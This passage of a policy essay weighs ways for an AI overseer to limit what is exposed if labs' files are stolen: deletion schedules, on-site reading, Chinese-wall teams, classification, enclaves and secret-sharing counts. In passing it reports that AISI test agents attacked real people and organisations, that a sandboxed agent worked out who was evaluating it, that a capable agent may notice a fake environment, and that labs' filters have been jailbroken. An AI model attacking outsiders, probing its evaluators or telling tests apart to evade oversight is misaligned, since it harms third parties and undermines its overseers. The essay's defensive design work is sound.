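European lawmakers have already faced a similar problem with software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about a security flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Often nobody has written a fix by then, so the authorities hold a list of flaws that attackers can still exploit.

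### The dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act

In October 2023, while the act was still a draft, 56 experts from organizations such as Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab asked lawmakers to reconsider its disclosure requirements. Their letter, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of government agencies would gain a real-time database of unfixed flaws, "creating a tempting target for malicious actors". The experts also feared that governments would use the flaws for spying, and that researchers would stop reporting flaws to companies if each report led to many official notices. The digital rights group EFF, which joined the letter, pointed out that hackers had previously breached intelligence agencies' stores of vulnerabilities.

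The experts wanted lawmakers to drop the reporting duty or change it. Under their proposed changes, companies would report a flaw only after a fix was public, and within 72 hours of its release. Agencies could not use the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. Companies would not have to report flaws that only good-faith researchers had exploited.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, which applies whether or not a fix exists. They limited the reporting duty to flaws that a malicious actor has exploited, which leaves out good-faith research. They also changed who receives a report first. The draft sent reports to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass them on. Under the final act, the manufacturer reports to the national incident response team in the country where it makes most of its security decisions. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, and the national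 team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

The final act also requires little detail at first. The first warning mainly discloses that a flaw exists and which product it affects. A notice due within 72 hours describes the flaw and the attack in general terms. The full account, which would be the most useful document to an attacker, is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so customers should usually be able to protect themselves by the time it arrives.

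A national team can withhold a report from other countries on security grounds, for instance at the manufacturer's request. In rarer cases, such as when sharing the report would itself create an imminent high risk, the manufacturer can also withhold most of it from ENISA for a while. ENISA then learns that a report exists, which product it concerns and roughly how the attack works. If ENISA sees a danger to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the national team release the rest.

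The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page dates a further rule on these delays to December 11, 2025, when the Commission adopted it. It is now Delegated Regulation 2026/881, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). An independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), lists three grounds for delay:

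- the information is too sensitive to pass on yet
- the team due to receive it can't guarantee to keep it secure
- someone has compromised the reporting platform, or it is out of service

The ground for delay based on the recipient's security would be worth copying in AI oversight, since it makes an agency check a partner's defenses before sending a file. But the act does little to reduce the number of copies. A report of a flaw in a product sold in all 27 member states can reach 27 national teams and ENISA, and a delay only postpones this. The rules on delay also don't stop a national team from using a flaw for spying, because that team may be the first to receive the report.

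### Reporting since September 2026

ENISA switched on the reporting platform on September 11, 2026, the day the reporting duty took effect (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Companies type each report into a web form because the first version doesn't accept automatic submissions from their software. The platform will later accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses.

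Users need two-step verification to log in to ENISA's reporting platform. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a company can register up to 21 representatives, each of whom can read all the reports the company has submitted. ENISA must tell the national teams and the Commission about any security incident on the platform. Many AI overseers don't appear to have a similar duty to tell the labs about security incidents.

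The day before the deadline, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from a German industry association, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. On December 1, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) described the German government's first assessment, which found that reporting was working but testing bodies and capacity still needed attention.

It is too early to say whether the experts were right about the target. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028, and a first three months without a detected breach would prove little, because the intruder at the American bank regulator went unnoticed for 21 months.

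The act's gradual release of detail may suit AI better than software. The experts argued that a skilled person who knows only that a flaw exists can often reconstruct it. But people already know that jailbreaks exist, since AISI has found one in every system it tested, so an early notice that names the model and the type of misuse would give a thief very little. The full method could help a thief more, because a lab may tell its overseer about a weakness that no attacker has found, whereas at least one attacker already knows about any flaw reported under the act.

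### Keeping conclusions instead of documents

An overseer can review a document without keeping it. Suppose Elm, one of the four invented labs, submits an 80-page safety case. After the review, the overseer could keep one page recording whether it accepted the argument, which safeguards the decision relied on, and which problems Elm has promised to fix and by when. A thief who stole this page would learn that Elm depends on a filter and that the reviewers doubted one of its tests, but would not get the filter's thresholds or the prompts that got past it.

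Hurel and colleagues list this idea, data minimisation, among the established security principles they adapt for outside evaluators. Another is to "assume breach", or plan as if an intruder will eventually get in. An overseer that followed this principle would ask what would happen if a rival soon obtained each document it holds, and would have to justify keeping any whose leak would do harm.

The regulator's staff need to see the labs' raw documents, even though the regulator would hold still less information if the labs kept the documents and wrote the summaries themselves. Anthropic's first account of its models' hacking incidents was milder than its later one, and an overseer with only the first account would have had no basis to object. Details also make tests better, and AISI credited its work with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to the non-public tools and safeguard details that both companies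 had supplied. The regulator therefore has to reduce what it holds by limiting what staff keep after they have seen the documents.

Keeping less information can make an old decision harder to review. If Elm's filter fails in November, investigators will want to know what the reviewers saw in March, and a one-page record may not include enough detail. The overseer can require Elm to keep the original document for several years. It can also keep a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that a program computes from the text and that changes if anyone alters a word. If Elm later produces a document with a different fingerprint, the overseer knows that it isn't the one its staff reviewed.

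A short file can still be dangerous. A conclusion such as "This technique defeats the filters at Alder, Cedar and Elm" may be more useful to an attacker than all three labs' safety cases. The regulator could reduce the danger by recording that the three labs share weakness number 17 and leaving the description of that weakness with the labs. A thief would then know which labs to study, but would still have to find the technique.

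### Reading documents at the lab

Bank examiners have long worked inside the banks they supervise, and they kept that access even when large banks stopped sending files to the OCC after its breach.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one country can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, but the host may protect its secrets. Before the inspectors reach a sensitive area, it can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid isn't evidence of a violation.

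If an AI overseer read documents in a reading room at each lab and kept only brief notes, it would not hold most of the second copy counted in the loss model. The yearly risk to the full document would then fall from 14.5% in that model to about 10%, which is the risk at the lab itself.

The travel is manageable. If five labs each produce four files a year, and each file requires a four-day visit by two analysts, the 20 visits take 160 working days, or about three-quarters of one person's year. Repeated visits to check details would add to this. Urgent reports can't wait for a trip, because an overseer that needs to warn four other labs about a jailbreak the same night has to receive the method before then.

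Reading on site also lets the lab watch what the overseer's analysts read. If an analyst asks for the same monitoring logs three times, Cedar can guess what worries the overseer and tidy up before anyone asks a formal question. Cedar may also decide what to put in the room, and if access is voluntary, it is likely to share the least when it has something to hide. The law requires a bank to open its books, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make labs share their models and relies on their goodwill.

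The most serious drawback is that labs become harder to compare. An analyst at Birch can't search Alder's documents at the same time, and the two labs may describe the same weakness in different words. The analyst could carry notes from one lab to the next, but detailed notes would slowly recreate the combined file on the analyst's laptop. A standard form would help. If every analyst records the same dozen facts, such as the filter's supplier and the date of its last outside test, the overseer can compare those facts and leave everything else at the labs.

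### Deleting files on a schedule

An overseer can limit how much information it holds by deleting files after a fixed period. If five labs each send four files a year, an overseer that deletes nothing will hold 200 files after ten years. If it deletes each file after one year, it will never hold more than 20.

The number of files in the store generally equals the number that arrive each year times the number of years each is kept. But an intruder who stays also copies the files that arrive during the break-in. The table compares an intruder who copies the store in one night with one who stays for 21 months, as the bank regulator's intruder did. Both get in after the store has been running for ten years.

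| How long the overseer keeps each file | Files copied in one night | Files copied over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Forever | 200 | 235 |
| One year | 20 | 55 |
| 90 days | 5 | 40 |

Keeping files for one year instead of permanently makes a large difference in both cases. Shortening that to 90 days cuts the quick theft by three-quarters, but the patient thief still gets 40 files, down from 55. At that point, spending money to detect intruders sooner is probably worth more than a stricter deletion schedule.

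Counting files also overstates the benefit of deletion, because the files that remain are the newest. A rival might learn a great deal from last week's release plan but nothing from one written eight years ago. Deleting old files helps mainly by removing information that stays useful for years, such as how a lab arranges its security or how fast it has progressed over several years. The site layouts in the American chemical plant database were also this kind of information.

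The deletion schedule should therefore depend on the type of information. A description of an unfixed jailbreak could be deleted as soon as the labs have fixed it and the overseer has checked the fix. ENISA does something similar with software flaws, adding them to a public database once manufacturers have fixed them, which leaves no secret to steal. Scores need to be kept longer because an overseer wants to see trends, but a table of scores takes up only one page, and the overseer can keep it after deleting the transcripts behind it.

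An overseer that deletes its transcripts can't search them later, which is how the American testing center found cheating. If labs were required to keep their own transcripts, the overseer could run such a search at the lab. This works only for tests that the lab ran or could see. If the overseer hid its questions from the lab, it has the only copy of the transcripts, and must either keep them and risk theft or delete them and lose the chance of later discoveries.

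Public agencies can't always delete what they like. American agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule the National Archives has approved, and a pending lawsuit can stop destruction. Deletion can also hide an overseer's mistakes, so it would be sensible to keep records of the overseer's own decisions and the reasons for them, and delete mainly what the labs supplied.

Deletion usually fails because copies remain. An analyst who emails a roadmap to three colleagues creates copies in four mailboxes, and the office may back up each mailbox every night. Even if the office deletes the official copy on schedule, the others can survive for years.

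### Separate teams and the Brewer-Nash rule

Accountants, consultants and investment banks often work for competing clients, and have long used internal barriers to keep one client's secrets from the people advising another. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash turned this practice into a rule that a computer can enforce. Under their rule, a person's access depends on what they have already read, rather than on their rank or job as in most access rules.

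The rule works like this for an analyst at the overseer:

1. The office sorts its documents by company, so that everything about Birch is in one set.
2. It groups competing companies into a conflict class. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm form one class, and two rival chip makers might form another.
3. A new analyst has read nothing and may open any company's set.
4. Once the analyst opens a document about Birch, the sets for Alder, Cedar and Elm close to that analyst. Everything else about Birch stays open.
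5. The analyst may still open one chip maker's set, because chip makers don't compete with labs. The other chip maker's set then closes too.

An office that limits each analyst to one of five competing labs needs at least five analysts to cover them all. No analyst can then take more than one lab's secrets to a new employer, and the office doesn't have to decide in advance who will cover which lab.

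Information can get past limits on reading if analysts copy it from one company's set into another's. Suppose one analyst follows Alder and a chip maker, and another follows Birch and the same chip maker. If the first analyst copies Alder's training plan into the chip maker's set, the second can read it there without opening Alder's. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar people from writing in one company's set if they can read identifiable information from another's. This prevents the copying, but it would also stop both analysts from writing up what they learned about the companies they follow, so an overseer would probably have to give suppliers their own analysts.

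Supplier P makes filters for Alder, Cedar and Elm, so its set contains secrets from three competing labs. The office would have to split that set by customer, or treat anyone who opens it as having read about all three.

### Why comparison needs an exception

The Brewer-Nash rule, strictly applied, makes a central overseer pointless. It forbids anyone from reading the results of two competing labs, but someone has to read both to say which lab has the weaker safeguards. The office would carry the risk of being a single target and learn no more than five separate offices would.

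Brewer and Nash make an exception for "sanitized" information, which contains no clue to the company it came from. Sanitizing works well for a bank with hundreds of clients but badly for a regulator with four labs. An analyst on the Birch team who sees an unlabeled list of scores, 58, 62, 69 and 71, will recognize Birch's 71 and know that Birch leads.

A better exception is to let a few people read every lab's information. Suppose 30 analysts work in five teams, each covering one lab, and three other people may read everything. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that someone leaks every lab's information is about 3%, compared with about 26% if all 30 analysts could read everything. The chance that at least one of the 33 people leaks something is still about 28%, but most leaks would concern one lab.

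The cross-readers don't need full files either. Each team could pass them the scores and a description of each open weakness, and they could ask for more when two descriptions look alike. Whatever they write should go in its own locked store, because their comparisons are the most concentrated part of the combined file. A log of which documents they open, with a reason for each, would make misuse easier to spot.

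Testers may also need an exception, because five walled-off teams would produce less comparable results and need more jailbreak experts. A single team could attack every lab's models without reading the labs' roadmaps or safety cases, though its members would still remember which attacks worked.

The rule has no time limit, so an analyst who has read Birch's file can never switch to another lab. This would be difficult for a small office. Letting analysts switch after a year would be reasonable if they had seen only scores and release dates, most of which would be out of date by then. The wait should be longer for those who have seen security arrangements, which stay current for longer.

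Barring each team from the other teams' files does little against a hacker who takes over an administrator account, as the bank regulator's intruder did, because such an account can often open every team's files. To stop this, an overseer has to encrypt each lab's files with a different key and make sure that no single account can use all the keys.

Models under test can also pick up information that an overseer holds. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an open-source agent that AISI placed in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on its own research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name despite the initial countermeasures, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some research activities. The post doesn't describe an agent finding another lab's secrets, but if Birch's model runs on the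 same platform as Alder's and can find traces of earlier work, Birch could learn something about Alder from its own model's transcripts. An overseer that separates its human teams should therefore also test each lab's models in a separate environment.

### Classification

Classifying the combined file would put it on isolated networks, restrict it to people with security clearances and add criminal penalties for leaks. These measures would help protect it from a foreign intelligence service. Where the law doesn't allow officials to classify a lab's commercial papers, the overseer can still keep them on a system built to the standard for classified networks.

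Classification makes a store of information harder to reach, but it doesn't make the store smaller. If an intruder gets in, or an employee with clearance sells what they know, the loss is as large as before. Even the best-protected agencies have had such losses. Starting in 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, which now also helps oversee AI models. Attackers used one of these tools in the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals and companies around the world.

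Classification also hinders the overseer's most useful work. A Cedar engineer without a clearance can't read a classified description of a hole in Cedar's filter. The overseer could give a few people at each lab clearances or prepare an unclassified version, but both take time, and attackers can use the hole in the meantime. Most partner governments and the researchers who could find mistakes in the overseer's tests would also lose access.

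It makes sense to classify a narrow set of documents, such as the cross-readers' comparisons of unfixed weaknesses. Classifying everything would mostly hide the overseer's work from people with good reason to check it.

### Dividing the work among several bodies

A government could also give each lab to a different office, which, as the loss model showed, makes thefts smaller but more frequent.

Dividing information by type keeps more of the benefits of central oversight than dividing it by lab. If one body received roadmaps and another tested models, a thief who broke into one of them couldn't link a model's score to its release date. The testers could still compare every lab's scores, and the body with the roadmaps could still add up every lab's demand for chips.

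Splitting the information among separate bodies fails if they keep sending each other their files. Testers will want to know which model comes out first so that they can test it first, and the simplest way to tell them is to forward the labs' roadmaps. But testers only need a list of models in order of release, which the planning body could send without dates, although even the order reveals something.

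Dividing oversight among several bodies can easily leave each of them holding copies of the same information. In Europe's software reporting system, national teams receive the reports, but ENISA normally receives all of them too, so there is still a central store, as well as dozens of smaller ones. A government that divides AI oversight would have to prevent this explicitly, by deciding which body may hold each type of document and requiring the others to ask it questions instead of taking copies.

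Having more agencies also creates more points where a warning might not be passed on. Even within OpenAI, what one team knew about the agents in May 2026 apparently didn't reach the people who handled the July outage. Several agencies with different rules and computer systems are unlikely to do better without practice.

### Tests that reveal only a result

In an ordinary test of a lab's model, one side has to trust the other. If the overseer sends its questions to the lab, the lab could train its model on them. If the lab sends its weights to the overseer, a thief has a second place to steal them from. Testing through an API keeps the weights at the lab, but the questions still pass through the lab's computers.

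Some methods offer mutual privacy, which means that the overseer never sees the weights and the lab never sees the questions. The most practical one at present uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test might run as follows:

1. The lab and the overseer agree on a program that will ask the questions, grade the answers and report one score. Both inspect its code.
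2. The enclave loads the program. The chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature, which shows that the enclave is running the agreed program and nothing else.
4. The lab sends the encrypted weights and the overseer sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

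A thief who later broke into the overseer would find the score and the overseer's own questions, but no weights and no transcripts.

Researchers have built working versions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for cases where the lab and the auditor don't trust each other, which ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. Anyone can download that model, so the experiment put no real secret at risk. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes work by AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on evaluating frontier models. No overseer appears to have published a result obtained entirely this way for an unreleased frontier model.

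An enclave that releases only a score often doesn't give testers enough information. A tester looking for jailbreaks reads each answer before choosing the next attempt, and AISI's two weeks of improvements to one agent's software show how much a result can depend on this kind of adjustment. If the enclave also releases the transcripts, the overseer again holds much of the sensitive material. The method suits a fixed test that experts have already developed in a more open setting and that the overseer repeats on every lab's models.

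Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, especially with physical access to the machine, and whoever houses the machine has that access. A lab that houses it could try to read the questions, and if the overseer houses it, a compromised enclave could expose the weights, which would be worse than losing any file discussed so far. A lab could also submit a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. A fingerprint of the tested weights would reveal the switch if someone later checked it against the weights the lab uses.

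### Counting without collecting

A related method lets an overseer learn something about all the labs together without holding any single lab's answer. Suppose a government wants to know how many of the four labs have a model that exceeds some danger threshold. Each lab's answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example, Birch and Elm have such a model.

Each lab splits its answer into three numbers and sends one to each of three offices. It picks the first two at random from 0 to 99, then picks the third so that the last two digits of the sum of all three give the answer. Alder's numbers, for example, add up to 200, which ends in 00, so its answer is 0.

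| Lab | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 41 | 75 | 84 | 200 | 0 |
| Birch | 37 | 90 | 74 | 201 | 1 |
| Cedar | 12 | 53 | 35 | 100 | 0 |
| Elm | 66 | 8 | 27 | 101 | 1 |
| Last two digits of each office's total | 56 | 26 | 20 | 102 | 2 |

Each office sees only its own column, adds it up, and announces the last two digits of the total. The three announcements add up to 102, and the last two digits of that sum give the count, 2. A thief who broke into two offices would learn nothing about any one lab beyond what the announced count reveals, because without the lab's third number every answer is equally likely. To rebuild the answers, the thief would have to break into all three offices.

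The government learns how widespread the danger is, but not which labs to contact. Labs could also lie, and nobody could tell which one had. Combining the two methods would help, since an enclave could run the test and split the verified result before anyone saw it. This combination is only a design so far, and even then the total can reveal individual results when there are so few labs. With four labs, for example, a count of 0 or 4 reveals every lab's result.

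### AISI's security changes in October 2026

One overseer, AISI, recently tightened its security after an accident. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its agents attacked real people and organizations in July 2026. By October 1 it had finished the first phase of security changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

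AISI promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they run, and reconsider how it designs tests and their environments. The main aim was to protect outsiders from the agents, and the effect on the labs' information is mostly indirect.

The internet controls probably help the labs most. An agent that can reach any website can post things there, as one did in July, and its posts could include details of the test or the model's instructions. Restricting agents' internet access also leaves fewer ways for an agent or an intruder to send data out.

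Live monitoring could catch an agent copying files without permission. But more people or programs then read the transcripts as they are produced, and AISI has to protect whatever the monitors record. Redesigned tests have no clear effect on how safe the labs' files are.

None of the three commitments concerns how long the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a lab's documents, how many of its staff can read several labs' files, or whether it stores them apart. AISI may well have rules on these things, but the changes after the incident were about what agents can do to the outside world. Some of its other work is more relevant to theft. In the July tests, according to its incident report, it ran the agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, to isolate them from its other systems. Earlier that month, its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for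 configuration mistakes, a project it lists among its updates. Thieves often get in through such mistakes, so finding one helps protect every file on the platform.

Tighter controls may make some tests less informative. After that summer's incidents, security firms argued that testers need realistic conditions to measure what a model can do, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026). An attacker's agent would have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate the danger. As a compromise, testers could put a copy of part of the internet inside the sandbox, but a convincing copy takes work to build, and a capable agent may notice that it is fake.

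### Comparing the designs

Most of these designs can be combined, and they offset each other's weaknesses. An overseer could read safety cases at the lab, keep a one-page decision and a fingerprint of each case, and delete descriptions of jailbreaks once every affected lab has fixed them. A few cross-readers could compare scores and unfixed weaknesses in a separately encrypted store. That store would still be worth stealing, but it would be small enough to guard closely, and its contents would change every few months.

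Such an arrangement would help least with urgent reports of unfixed weaknesses. The overseer needs to get the full method quickly and try it on every lab's models, so none of the designs can keep the method entirely out of the overseer's store. They can only shorten how long it is kept and limit who sees it.

The table rates each design on its own, compared with one office that keeps everything and lets all its analysts read it.

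| Design | Cross-lab insight kept | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Keep conclusions, not documents | Most, but staff can't recheck old evidence without going back to the lab | Methods, thresholds and evidence; the comparisons themselves remain exposed |
| Read documents at the lab | Some, through standard notes; too slow for urgent warnings | Nearly all of the overseer's copy; the lab's own copy is as exposed as before |
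| Delete each file after one year | Nearly all for current models; long trends survive if scores do | 180 of 200 files after ten years, but none of the newest |
| Strict Brewer-Nash rule | Almost none | A leaker can expose only one lab; a hacker with administrator access can still take everything |
| Separate teams with three cross-readers | Nearly all | Yearly chance of a leak covering every lab falls from about 26% to 3% in the example |
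| Classification | Nearly all inside government; labs and partners receive less | Makes theft less likely, but a successful theft is just as large |
| Separate bodies for each lab | Little, unless they exchange files | Thieves rarely get the full set, provided the bodies don't share a flaw |
| Separate bodies for each type of information | Comparisons within each type | Links between a lab's scores and its plans |
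| Tests that return only a result | Scores and counts, without explanations | Transcripts, and any need to hold the model |
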